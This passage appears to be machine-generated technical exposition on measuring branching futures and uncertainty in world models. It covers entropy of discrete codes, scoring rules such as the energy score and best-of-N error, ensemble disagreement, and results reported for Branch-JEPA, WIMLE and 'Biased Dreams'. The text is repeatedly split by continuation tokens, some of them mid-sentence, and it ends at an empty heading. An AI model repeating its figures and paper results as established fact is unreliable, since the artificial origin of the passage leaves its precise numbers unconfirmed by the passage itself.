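The figures show how often each test reported several modes. Mud-pod did best on data with known groups, but nobody has shown that it works on a world model's predictions. Also, 1,000 samples per prediction is a lot for a video generator to produce.

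Clustering algorithms estimate the number of groups directly, but their estimates vary widely. On data covering all ten handwritten digits, Kolyvakis and Likas got an average of 36 clusters from one standard algorithm, 35 from two others, two from a fourth and one from a fifth. Their own method, which uses mud-pod to decide when to split a cluster, found nine. Some algorithms also treat small groups as noise. If the minimum group size is five, it takes a little over 900 samples in total to have a 95% chance of drawing at least five from a branch with 1% probability.

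Reducing each sample to a few variables that matter for the task is often easier. Song and colleagues sort predicted car paths into four events by where they end. A path that ends within two metres of its start is a stop, and the others count as left, right or straight depending on whether they end at least 30 degrees to one side. This gives a probability for each event without clustering. But fixed boundaries can create groups that aren't in the data. If the predicted directions form a single peak at 30 degrees, half of them will count as "left" and half as "straight".

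### Entropy of discrete codes

DreamerV3 and many other recent world models predict G categorical variables with K classes each. As Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, the model outputs a probability for every class of every variable. If it samples the variables independently, the entropy of the whole prediction is the sum of their entropies:

H = −Σ_g Σ_c p_gc ln p_gc

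Here p_gc is the probability of class c for variable g. The maximum is G ln K, or 111 nats for 32 variables with 32 classes. Dividing by this maximum gives a number between 0 and 1, as with MCE, and no sampling is needed.

DreamerV3's predictions have some entropy even when the outcome is clear, because the model mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every variable to keep each class's probability above zero. This gives an otherwise certain variable about 0.088 nats of entropy, or 2.8 nats in total across 32 variables. If a pedestrian is equally likely to step out or wait, and a single variable encodes the choice, that uncertainty adds at most 0.69 nats. A monitor should therefore compare the entropy with its value in situations where the outcome is clear, rather than with zero.

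Training can also raise the entropy. *DreamFormer* (2026), which uses 64 variables with 32 classes, adds a training term that maximises the normalised entropy of the codes inferred from actual images, to prevent the codes from collapsing. The model learns to match its predictions to those codes, so part of the predictions' entropy may come from this term and not from the environment.

A more basic problem is that many small uncertainties add up. Suppose 20 variables encode the positions of leaves on a tree, and each is split evenly between two classes. Together they contribute 13.9 nats and allow about a million different codes, although none of these differences matter to a driver. The pedestrian adds only 0.69 nats, which is hard to notice in the total.

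The calculated entropy also depends on how many variables encode the same event. If ten variables all change when the pedestrian steps out, there are still only two outcomes, and the true entropy is 0.69 nats. But a model that predicts each variable independently gives all ten an even split, totalling 6.9 nats. Most of its samples then mix "steps out" and "waits", since only two of the 1,024 combinations are consistent. Training discourages such redundant codes because they increase the prediction loss, but it is impossible to tell from the entropy alone whether any remain.

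Since different codes can decode to the same scene, the entropy may also be positive when there is only one outcome. Ordinary class labels also carry no information about distance. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) points out that they cannot represent order, and instead uses codes made of ordered numbers, so that 0 is closer to 0.5 than to −1. The entropy of one such number is 0.69 nats whether it has equal chances of being 0 or 0.5, which may just be a slightly blurred position, or equal chances of being −1 or 1, which may mean there are two separate outcomes.

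A safer procedure is to sample complete codes, decode them, and group the outcomes, though this brings back the sample-size problem. Entropy can also be low when the model is confidently wrong. In one test by Wen and colleagues, it gave no warning of any of 20 falls.

### Counting weighted branches

A model such as Branch-JEPA lists its futures with their probabilities, so no sampling is necessary. The effective number of branches, exp H(π), counts duplicates separately. The version that Song and colleagues use for latent states, the collision-adjusted count, corrects for this ("collision" here means that two draws land in nearly the same place):

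N = 1 / Σₖ Σₗ πₖ πₗ 1{‖uₖ − uₗ‖ ≤ 0.10}

Each u is a predicted latent state scaled to length 1, and the indicator 1{…} is 1 if two branches are within 0.10 of each other and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the probability that two random draws from the list are the same branch or near-duplicates.

Suppose a model predicts that the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.5 and has two identical branches for waiting, with 0.25 each. The entropy of the weights is 0.5 ln 2 + 2 × 0.25 ln 4 = 1.04, so the effective number is e^1.04 = 2.83. Two draws both land on "steps out" with probability 0.25 and both on "waits" with probability 0.25, so the collision-adjusted count is 1/0.5 = 2, which is correct. Other lists give these results:

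| Branches | Weights | Effective number | Collision-adjusted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps out, waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Steps out, waits, waits | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Waits, waits, waits | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 3 | 1 |
| Steps out, waits | 0.05, 0.95 | 1.22 | 1.10 |

The last row shows that the two counts can differ even when there are no duplicates. In that case, the collision-adjusted count is 1/Σπₖ², which is lower than the effective number whenever the weights are unequal. Uneven weights may therefore explain part of why one version of Song and colleagues' six-branch model had a collision-adjusted count of 4.26 rather than six.

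Both counts are also close to 1 for the rare step into the road, and would be even closer for a 1% danger. Song and colleagues also used a plain count of distinct branches with a probability of at least 0.01 to audit whether predicted paths stay on drivable ground. By that count, the last row has two branches.

The definition of a duplicate matters for safety too. Two paths that pass an obstacle on opposite sides may end at the same point, and the one-metre rule that Song and colleagues apply to endpoints would count them as one. In their drivable-ground audit, they instead compare whole paths and merge those that are on average within half a metre of each other, which would count the two routes as separate.

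A monitor also has to identify each branch by its decoded outcome rather than its number. Huang warns that mixture components may swap, split or change meaning from one situation to the next. The same can happen to branches, so branch 2 may not always mean "steps out".

### Pixels, latent states, positions or costs

The number of modes also depends on what one measures. Suppose a car is driving at a constant speed towards a pedestrian who may wait, cross in time or stop in the car's lane, each with probability one third. Behind the pedestrian, an advertising screen will show one of two pictures. The same future then has a different number of groups in each space:

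| Space | Number of groups | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 6 | Each of the three movements can occur with either picture |
| Latent state | Depends on the encoder | The encoder may drop the screen or merge two of the movements |
| Positions of car and pedestrian | 3 | The screen no longer matters |
| Cost (1 for a collision, otherwise 0) | 2 | Waiting and crossing in time cost the same |

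Pixels are a poor choice for monitoring multimodality because harmless visual differences count as much as dangerous ones. For example, handwritten 1s have several modes in pixel space, which Kolyvakis and Likas attribute to people writing the digit with one stroke or two. Latent states are smaller, but groups of them may not match events on the road.

Costs relate most directly to danger, but they can form separate groups even when the predicted movements don't. If a sliding car's predicted stopping point has a single peak right at the edge of a barrier, about half of the futures have a cost of 1 and half have a cost of 0. The number of groups also depends on the action. If braking early would avoid the pedestrian in all three cases, braking has one group of costs, at 0, while driving on has two.

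The share of futures with a high cost is therefore more useful than the number of peaks for deciding whether an action is dangerous. But costs don't show how to avoid the danger. A pedestrian who stops in the left half of the lane and one who stops in the right half lead to the same cost, but the car would have to swerve in opposite directions. A planner therefore also needs the predicted positions.

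## Scoring predicted futures against real outcomes

A prediction can have several well-separated modes, none of which ever happens. Predictions are hard to check because each real situation has only one outcome. If a model gives a pedestrian a 30% chance of stepping out and the pedestrian waits, that probability may still have been correct. Researchers therefore score each prediction against the outcome that occurred and average the scores over many situations.

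Comparing predicted futures with real outcomes works only with a suitable score. In *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) require the score to be strictly proper. This means that if the same situation repeats indefinitely, the true distribution gets a better average score than any other. With only a few cases, a wrong prediction can still score better by chance.

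### Likelihood, energy score and squared error

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an outcome y is −ln p(y), where p is the predicted density. The energy score, which Branch-JEPA also uses for training, needs only samples:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

X and X′ are independent draws from the prediction, and the second term lowers the score more when the prediction is more spread out. Both scores are strictly proper, and lower is better.

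If the true distribution is available, as in a simulation, the energy distance compares it with the prediction directly. With Y and Y′ drawn from the true distribution, it is

D² = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

*MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting animal movements, derives the connection between the two:

average ES = ½D² + ½E‖Y − Y′‖

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the model with the lowest average energy score is also the closest to the true distribution of outcomes in energy distance, even though only one outcome was observed in each situation.

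For the object that lands near −1 or +1 with equal probability and a scatter of 0.1, five predictions have these average scores:

| Prediction | Squared error of the mean | NLL | Energy score | Energy distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both branches, weights 0.5 and 0.5 (correct) | 1.01 | −0.19 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Single Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Both branches, weights 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.65 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
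| Only the branch at +1 | 2.01 | 99.1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Exactly 0, with no spread | 1.01 | Infinite | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Squared error, which blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, gives the correct prediction the same score as one that can never come true. The average squared error of a guess c is Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)², which is lowest when c equals the mean, E[Y].

Scoring each sample separately and averaging the squared errors is worse because, as Zhou and colleagues show, it also penalizes the prediction for its own variance. The correct prediction would score 2.02, while a prediction of 0, an impossible outcome, would still score 1.01. A model could therefore improve its score by removing real spread from its predictions.

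Likelihood and the energy score rank the second and third rows in opposite orders. The energy score ranks the single Gaussian above a mixture with the right branches and the wrong weights, even though the Gaussian puts much of its probability where the object never lands. A planner that must avoid an obstacle between two routes needs the branches in the right places, while one that compares risks also needs the right weights, so it makes sense to report both scores.

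The energy score and the NLL also differ in how strongly they penalize a model for missing a rare danger. Suppose the branch at −1 is a collision with a probability of 1%, and a model leaves it out. Its average energy score is worse than the correct model's by only about 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. This difference varies so much between situations that it takes about 1,600 of them for the average difference to exceed two standard errors. The NLL rises by about 200 nats at the first collision, which occurs after 100 situations on average. However, such large penalties also mean that one mislabelled outcome can dominate the average NLL.

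Likelihood also requires a density. Most diffusion models need a lot of computation to provide one, and a finite list of exact futures gives zero density to everything that isn't on the list. The energy score works for both, but a program will underestimate the spread in the second term if it averages over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. With 16 samples, this error makes the correct prediction in the table look worse by 0.033 and doesn't change the score of the prediction of exactly 0.

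Zhou and colleagues note that the energy score is also comparatively insensitive to how positions at different times in a trajectory depend on one another. They add a variogram score, which compares predicted and observed differences between pairs of time steps. On repeated drives by 11 drivers, fitting two car-following models with the energy score gave the best predictions among the simulation-based methods they tried, but the predicted ranges were still too narrow and missed persistent disturbances.

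### Brier score and calibration error

To check the probability of an event, such as a pedestrian stepping out, one can use the Brier score:

BS = (q − o)²

Here q is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise. With more than two possible events, the squared errors are usually summed. For the event "lands near +1", the correct prediction averages 0.25, the one with weights 0.1 and 0.9 averages 0.41, and the one without the left branch averages 0.50. The single Gaussian also averages 0.25 because it assigns the correct probability to the right half of the line. The Brier score is strictly proper for the event's probability but does not measure where the branches are.

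The expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether events predicted with a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. It sorts predictions into bins by probability:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |f_b − q_b|

Bin b contains n_b of the n predictions, q_b is their average predicted probability, and f_b is the fraction of them for which the event happened. If a bin contains predictions for 100 pedestrians, each given a 0.2 probability of stepping out, and 30 of them do, the bin has an error of 0.1.

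A low calibration error does not make a prediction useful. Suppose half of the pedestrians step out with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. A model that always predicts 0.5 has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a model that predicts the correct probability for each group.

### Best-of-N error

Driving researchers often count only the nearest of a model's N guesses, a measure that Makansi and colleagues call the oracle error:

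best-of-N error = minₖ ‖xₖ − y‖

Scoring only the predicted future closest to the real outcome avoids penalizing a model for predicting alternatives that did not occur, but it also leaves bad guesses unpenalized. *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score* (Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull, 2024) shows that this method can be misleading and is not strictly proper, meaning that a wrong distribution can score at least as well as the true one.

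Suppose the object lands at +1 with probability 0.95 and at −1 with probability 0.05, with no scatter. The model draws N guesses and gives the rare branch a probability q. It makes an error of 2 only if every guess is on the wrong side, so its average error is

2 [0.95 qᴺ + 0.05 (1 − q)ᴺ]

The q that minimises this depends on N:

| Number of guesses | Probability of the rare branch with the lowest error |
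| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 6 | 36% |
| 20 | 46% |

When only the closest of six guesses is scored, a model that gives the rare branch a 36% probability has an error about 85% lower than a model that gives it the correct 5%. This is because once the common branch is almost certain to get a guess, further guesses reduce the error more if they go to the rare branch. If the rare branch is a collision, a planner using the exaggerated probability would brake far too often.

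For continuous outcomes, *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) derives that the best density for drawing many guesses is approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled to a total probability of one. Taking the square root raises low densities relative to high ones. Thiede and Brahma tested this by drawing 256 guesses at a time from a standard Gaussian raised to different powers. The error was lowest at a power of 0.5, which gives a distribution 41% wider than the true one.

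The distortion depends on the number of dimensions. Using squared distance, Zhou and colleagues find that the preferred spread of a Gaussian eventually settles 73% above the true value in one dimension but only 0.08% above it in 1,200. But reaching that limit would take an impractical number of guesses. In their 1,200-dimensional test, the preferred spread grew by more than 130% as the number of runs increased to 2,000. Research groups using different numbers of runs would therefore favour different models.

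Best-of-N can also reward a model for leaving out a rare branch if the model chooses its guesses instead of drawing them at random. Omitting a branch that has a 1% probability and lies three metres from the nearest other guess adds only 0.03 metres to the average error. Placing the sixth guess among the more likely outcomes may reduce the error by more. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes such clustering among models built for the distance-based measure on Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded driving scenes. The main measure on the Waymo benchmark rewards covering different endpoints, so models tuned for one measure tend to do badly on the other.

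One way to keep best-of-N error from shaping what a model learns is to train on likelihood first, then draw samples from the prediction and calculate which six trajectories would do best on each measure. A model trained this way achieved the best results on all of Waymo's motion-prediction measures without retraining for each one. Best-of-N error can still be used to check coverage.

### MDN-VJEPA's test with a known distribution

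In his two-branch experiment, Huang knew the true distribution, so he could compare the energy distance with scores based on single outcomes. Each model trained on 6,000 examples, each with one outcome and no label for the branch. The Gaussian network had 10,597 parameters and the mixture network 10,570. Averaged over five seeds, the results were:

| | Energy distance | Energy score | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
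| Single predicted point | 0.8685 | 0.9894 | Not applicable |
| Single Gaussian of matching size | 0.1913 | 0.6493 | 0.826 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.0022 | 0.5554 | −0.793 |
| True distribution | 0 | 0.5541 | −0.816 |

Subtracting the true distribution's energy score from each model's and doubling the result gives 0.871, 0.190 and 0.003, close to the measured energy distances, as expected from the formula that connects the two measures. The energy score can therefore rank the models in real driving, where nobody knows the true distribution, but it cannot show how far the best model is from that distribution.

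The mixture's branch probabilities were off by 0.0115 on average. Huang could calculate this error only because he knew the true probability for every input. The calibration error, which can be calculated from outcomes alone, was 0.0271. Much of that may be chance, since even perfect probabilities would have a calibration error of about 0.025 with 2,000 test cases in ten equal bins. The mixture's variance estimates were also within about 6% of the true value for variance inside the branches and about 4% for variance between them.

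He then moved the branches closer together by reducing δ, which is half the distance between their centres:

| δ | Energy distance, single Gaussian | Energy distance, mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| 0.10 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| 0.25 | 0.0069 | 0.0011 |
| 0.50 | 0.0391 | 0.0010 |
| 1.00 | 0.1379 | 0.0012 |
| 1.25 | 0.1913 | 0.0022 |

The Gaussian is as good as the mixture only in the first two rows, where the branches nearly overlap. The mixture's advantage therefore comes from representing separate outcomes, not from being a more flexible network. In those two rows, the mixture still fits the density well, but its components don't correspond to identifiable branches, so their weights mean little as event probabilities.

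More scatter within the branches also helped the Gaussian, whose energy distance fell to 0.0144 when the standard deviation rose from 0.12 to 0.80, compared with 0.0034 for the mixture. When Huang made one branch more common, the mixture's energy distance stayed near 0.002. But even in his most uneven settings, the rarer branch occurred roughly one time in six, so the test does not cover rare collisions. The test also favours the mixture by design, because the true distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians and the network has exactly two components.

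### Branch-JEPA on recorded driving

Real traffic has no known distribution or number of branches. Song and colleagues tested Branch-JEPA on Argoverse 2, where the model receives five seconds of movement and part of a map and predicts the next six seconds for one road user. They trained on about 190,000 scenes, selected models on another 9,944 and evaluated them once on 24,988 official validation scenes, with five seeds per model. Every model except the single-prediction one returned six weighted trajectories.

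| Model | Energy score (metres) | Brier score | Effective number of branches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single prediction | 2.843 | 0.121 | 1 |
| Mixture density network | 2.383 | 0.101 | 3.85 |
| Branch-JEPA, winner-takes-all | 2.220 | 0.094 | 5.31 |
| Branches only in the decoder | 2.114 | 0.096 | 5.25 |
| Branch-JEPA, fixed equal weights | 2.103 | 0.093 | 6 |
| Branch-JEPA, full-set training | 2.077 | 0.092 | 5.80 |

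The Brier score covers four events: stopping, turning left, turning right and going straight.

The control that branches only in the decoder predicts one latent future and then turns it into six trajectories. It has the same number of trainable parameters after the encoder as Branch-JEPA and was also trained with the energy score. Branch-JEPA did better on the energy score, Brier score and effective number of branches with all five seeds, but the gain was small because the control achieved about 95% of the improvement from the single prediction to full Branch-JEPA. The control also had a better energy score than Branch-JEPA with winner-takes-all training, so the training objective mattered more here than where the branching took place.

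Learning the weights also made little difference. Fixing all six at one-sixth worsened the energy score by only about 1%, so most of the gain came from the positions of the trajectories. Equal weights give the highest possible effective number of branches, yet they scored worse, so a high number does not prove that a prediction is good.

Full-set training had the best Brier score but not the best calibration. Averaging Song and colleagues' per-seed results gives a calibration error of 0.016 for full-set training, 0.012 for winner-takes-all and 0.026 for the mixture network. They calculate calibration error only for the most probable event in each scene, so it does not show whether a predicted 1% chance of an unexpected turn is accurate. The scenes also contain few surprising events. The single-prediction model's Brier score implies that it chose the wrong event in only about 6% of scenes.

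The single-prediction model would be the better choice for a planner that could use only one predicted endpoint. Its endpoint was on average 5.58 metres from the real one, compared with 6.29 metres for Branch-JEPA's most probable branch. But a central prediction can be close to several possible endpoints without matching any of them, so this measure should not be used to choose between models of branching futures.

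Predicted branches that did not happen can still be checked against the map. In the main evaluation, Branch-JEPA placed 97.2% of its probability on trajectories with at least 95% of their points on drivable ground. In a separate comparison on vehicles and buses, the figure was 96.8% for Branch-JEPA and 98.2% for a single prediction. Most of the alternatives are therefore on the road, but the check does not cover collisions, lane connections or whether a car could physically follow the path.

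### Routes through the teleport maze

In OGBench's teleport maze, Song and colleagues could check individual branches because they knew which transitions were possible. Each model predicted up to eight next states from each cell. A prediction counted as a transition to another cell if its latent vector was similar enough to that cell's. They then deleted every transition that the real maze does not allow and checked whether a complete route from start to goal remained.

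Branch-JEPA's verified-route rate was 19.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points across seeds, and the mixture density network's was 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. In the single-prediction model, 82% of transitions were real, compared with 54% in Branch-JEPA and 18% in the mixture network. The single-prediction model still rarely found a route because it offered only one next state per cell.

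False transitions can make a model look much better than it is. In separate training runs, Song and colleagues searched the predicted maze without first removing the false transitions. The mixture network succeeded on 51.2% of the teleport tasks and Branch-JEPA on 74.8%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the drop does not exactly measure the effect of the false routes. Still, a planner that relied on the unchecked search would often choose a path it could not follow.

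The maze results come from winner-takes-all training, so they don't support the full-set training used for driving. They also measure predictions, not an agent's success. In a small test with three seeds, an agent moved through a different maze and replanned along the way. It succeeded 86.7% of the time with the mixture network and 66.7% with Branch-JEPA. Song and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

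### Why each design wins in its own paper

In Song and colleagues' paper, Branch-JEPA beats a mixture density network. But in Huang's navigation benchmark, a Gaussian mixture is closer to the truth than a list of weighted trajectories. The results do not contradict each other, because the two papers test the designs under different conditions.

Huang's simulator adds random scatter around each branch, which Gaussian components can match but a finite list cannot. He scored samples from the whole mixture. Both designs found the two branches, so the mixture's advantage came mainly from matching the scatter. His list-based model was a controlled baseline trained with the energy score, not a reproduction of Branch-JEPA, and he does not claim that mixtures are better in general.

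Song and colleagues scored only the mixture network's six component means and their weights, so the widths of its Gaussians did not affect its score. They trained the network on likelihood but trained full-set Branch-JEPA on the energy score, which they also used to rank the models. That gave Branch-JEPA an advantage on the energy score, though it also had the better Brier score.

The choice of standard deviations may also have limited the mixture network's performance. Song and colleagues tried 12 settings, and the best used fixed standard deviations of 0.5 in latent space and 4 metres on the road. These were the largest fixed values they tried, so larger ones might have worked better. A closer comparison would extend that range, score samples from the full mixture, and include a version of Branch-JEPA that also learns the scatter around each branch.

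## Separating real alternatives from the model's ignorance

A model trained only on dry roads may predict a single, sharp outcome for braking on ice. Every measure of multimodality, from MCE to the dip test, would then indicate one mode, because these measures use only the model's prediction. They are informative only where the training data covered the situation, so a monitor also needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce.

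### How an ensemble splits uncertainty

Researchers usually estimate a model's ignorance with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. Each member starts from different random weights and often trains on a bootstrap sample, a random draw from the data in which some examples repeat and others are left out. The members' predictions converge where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same outcomes, and tend to differ where there are no data to constrain them.

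Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the total uncertainty about an outcome Y into two parts:

H(Y) = E_w[H(Y | w)] + I(Y; w)

Here w is the ensemble member that makes the prediction, and H(Y) is the entropy of the pooled prediction, which is the average of the members' distributions. The first term on the right is the average entropy within members, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between outcome and member, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much the members disagree and is zero when they all predict the same distribution.

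This is the JSD formula with ensemble members in place of mixture components. The same calculation measures multimodality when applied to the components of one model and ignorance when applied to several models. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (2023) estimates disagreement between ensemble members with Kolchinsky and Tracey's pairwise formula instead of sampling, and *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (2024) extends this to ensembles of diffusion models.

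A second version uses variances and follows from the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E_w[Var(Y | w)] + Var_w(E[Y | w])

Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on 750 points, most of them on the left. Each point lay near one of two curves, 10 sin x or 10 cos x, with equal probability. Their network had a probability distribution over its weights, which acts like a very large ensemble. The aleatoric part was lowest where the curves cross and rose as they separated, while the epistemic part rose towards the right, where data were scarce.

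Disagreement can also depend on how hard the outcomes are to learn, not just on the number of examples. In a simulated canoe game, where paddlers who go over a waterfall return to the start, epistemic uncertainty was highest near the waterfall. Data were scarcer elsewhere, but the sudden jump back to the start was harder to learn.

### Agreement and disagreement for the wrong reasons

The split is reliable only if each member can represent the outcomes that occur. For the object that lands near −1 or +1 with equal probability, four ensembles give these results:

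| What the members predict | Average variance within members | Variance between members' means | Mutual information (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All predict both branches | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| All predict one Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Half predict only −1, half only +1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Half predict both branches, half the single Gaussian | 1.01 | 0 | 0.40 |

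With plenty of data, the Gaussian ensemble members all converge on a mean of 0, which matches neither of the two possible futures. Their agreement correctly indicates that the data are plentiful, but a monitor that treated it as proof of accuracy would accept a prediction centred where the object never lands.

When each member has collapsed onto one branch, the pooled prediction is exactly right, but the formula attributes nearly all the uncertainty to ignorance. An ensemble in an unfamiliar state, with half of its members predicting −1 and half +1, would produce the same numbers. Held-out outcomes can distinguish the two cases. On familiar situations, the collapsed members have an average negative log-likelihood of about 99, while their pooled prediction scores −0.19. Such a large penalty also makes complete collapse unlikely when members train on likelihood. Collapse is a greater risk with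 training methods that penalize a missing branch only slightly. If five members each collapse onto a random branch, there is a one in 16 chance that all five land on the same one, in which case the ensemble misses the other branch and shows no disagreement.

In the last row, the members predict distributions with different shapes but equal means. The variance between the means is zero, so the variance version does not detect the difference.

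Berry and Meger (2023), in *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling*, found that ensembles with Gaussian members failed to fit both branches of two-branch data. Different members could in theory cover different branches, but this isn't guaranteed. Ensembles of normalizing flows, which can represent complicated distributions, fitted both branches, and their members still disagreed more where data were scarce. However, flexible models can still confuse real alternatives with the model's ignorance. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes networks with latent noise variables that do this despite fitting the training data well.

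Many agents use a simpler ensemble. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues add several small networks to DreamerV3, train each to predict the encoded next observation by squared error, and use the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. Squared error trains the members to predict the mean of a random outcome, like the network that blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, so they learn to agree on that mean and not, as the paper argues, on the outcome's distribution. Their disagreement therefore cannot show how many futures there are, but it can still indicate how familiar a situation is, because it shrinks as data accumulate.

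Disagreement between ensemble members shrinks more slowly when outcomes vary. If each member predicts the average of n independent outcomes, the variance between members is Var(Y)/n. This is 1.01/n for the two-branch state and 0.01/n for the single-branch state, so the two-branch state needs 101 times as many examples to reach the same level of disagreement. A monitor with one threshold may therefore classify a common two-way choice as unfamiliar for a long time.

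In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement between ensemble members as a sign of model error, "assuming sufficient model capacity", and stop a rollout when disagreement exceeds a threshold. They also show that ordinary rollouts, which pick a random member at every step, can make the model's ignorance look like chance. In their example, a simulated random walk looked much more random than it was. They instead merge the Gaussian members into one, assuming that all of them estimate the same distribution. If some members had collapsed onto −1 and others onto +1, the merged Gaussian would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, although the disagreement threshold should stop the rollout first.

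### WIMLE: several outcomes in every member

*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) lets each ensemble member represent several outcomes. A member takes the state, the action and a random vector z, and outputs one next state and reward. For each recorded transition, training draws several values of z, generates a prediction from each, and moves only the closest prediction towards the real outcome. This is winner-takes-all training with random inputs instead of a fixed list of hypotheses, so different values of z come to predict different outcomes.

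The method covers the branches but may get their probabilities wrong, because it minimises a best-of-N error. With the four values of z used in the experiments, a model that minimised this error would assign a probability of about 27% to a branch whose true probability is 5%. Aghabozorgi and colleagues measured the agents' scores, not the accuracy of the branch probabilities.

Seven members with four values of z each produce 28 predictions for every imagined transition. The uncertainty σ is the standard deviation of these predictions, averaged over the reward and all the numbers in the state. Each imagined transition then gets a weight:

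w = 1 / (σ + 1)

The weight multiplies the transition's squared error when the agent trains its critic, the network that estimates future reward. Real transitions have a weight of 1. Applied to the object's position alone, the formula gives these weights:

| Prediction | σ | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One branch, which all members predict correctly | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Two branches, which all members predict correctly | 1.00 | 0.50 |
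| A different confident guess from each member, with the same total spread | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper gives the variance formula that would separate real alternatives from the model's ignorance, but the weight uses only the total variance. The weight is therefore as low for real alternatives as it is for ignorance.

Aghabozorgi and colleagues argue that this does not bias the critic. All outcomes of the same state and action share one weight, so their average value stays the same. Their proof assumes a critic that can fit every state and action separately. A real network has to trade errors in some states against errors in others, so halving the weight of states with several outcomes could make its estimates worse in those states, some of which may be critical.

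The method did very well on 40 simulated control tasks. The table compares it with two strong model-free agents, SimbaV2 and BRO, and with DreamerV3. Higher scores are better, and each is an average over the middle half of the runs:

| Tasks and training steps | WIMLE | SimbaV2 | BRO | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog and humanoid movement, 500,000 | 0.803 | 0.601 | 0.355 | 0.007 |
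| Dog and humanoid movement, 1 million | 0.897 | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.010 |
| HumanoidBench, 1 million | 0.898 | 0.799 | 0.530 | 0.007 |
| MyoSuite, 1 million | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.466 |

Aghabozorgi and colleagues report that WIMLE solved eight of 14 humanoid robot tasks from HumanoidBench, while SimbaV2 solved five and BRO solved four. WIMLE had no advantage on MyoSuite, which simulates muscles and bones.

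The ablations covered one task, humanoid running, with five seeds. Replacing the multimodal members with Gaussian ones, while keeping the weights, made the agent much worse. Setting all the weights to 1 slowed learning, and early in training the agent sometimes did worse than one without a world model. Both parts of the method therefore helped on this task. But simulated bodies mostly follow deterministic physics, and nobody checked whether the predicted alternatives could occur, so the multimodal members may have helped by fitting complicated movements better. The agents received measurements of the body instead of images, and used the model for training but not for planning.

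### Rollouts that drift towards familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement still reveals errors when a model learns from images and predicts latent states. They trained Dreamer-type models on four control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker move. Each task had five training runs of a million steps, each with an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They ran the tests with both Gaussian and categorical latent states.

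For each run, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each state they generated ten rollouts of 50 steps, which gave 500 samples per time step for each task's low-disagreement starts and 500 for its high-disagreement starts. A decoder turned the latent states into body positions. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted positions were from the simulated ones.

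| | Familiar start | Unfamiliar start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position error during the rollout | Grows | Grows |
| Ensemble disagreement | Stays low | Starts high, then quickly falls to the familiar level |

Berger and colleagues explain the fall by an attractor effect, in which the latent dynamics pull rollouts towards regions that the training data covered well. If a rollout starts with a person on a skateboard, which the training data never included, the model might be predicting an ordinary pedestrian after a few steps. All the members can predict a pedestrian's next step, so they agree, even though the real person is somewhere else.

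Disagreement may have fallen partly because the starting states were picked for extreme disagreement, and such states are usually followed by less extreme ones. This cannot explain the results from familiar starting states, where error grew while disagreement stayed low. The decoder is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the positions it produced remained accurate when the model received a new observation at each step.

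In a larger test with 5,000 samples per time step, the models also systematically overestimated rewards when they predicted without new observations. A trained agent spends much of its time in high-reward states, so these states are familiar, and a rollout that drifts towards them looks both safe and successful.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues ran an ensemble that predicts measured body states instead of latent ones. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, as a monitor would need. They describe the attractor as a qualitative observation, based on two-dimensional plots of the rollouts. Their finding that error grew without a matching growth in disagreement is better supported, though it covers only four simulated tasks and one family of models. They suspect that the latent dynamics are the cause, in which case a better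 uncertainty estimate would not be enough.

### Evidence counts and trust along a rollout

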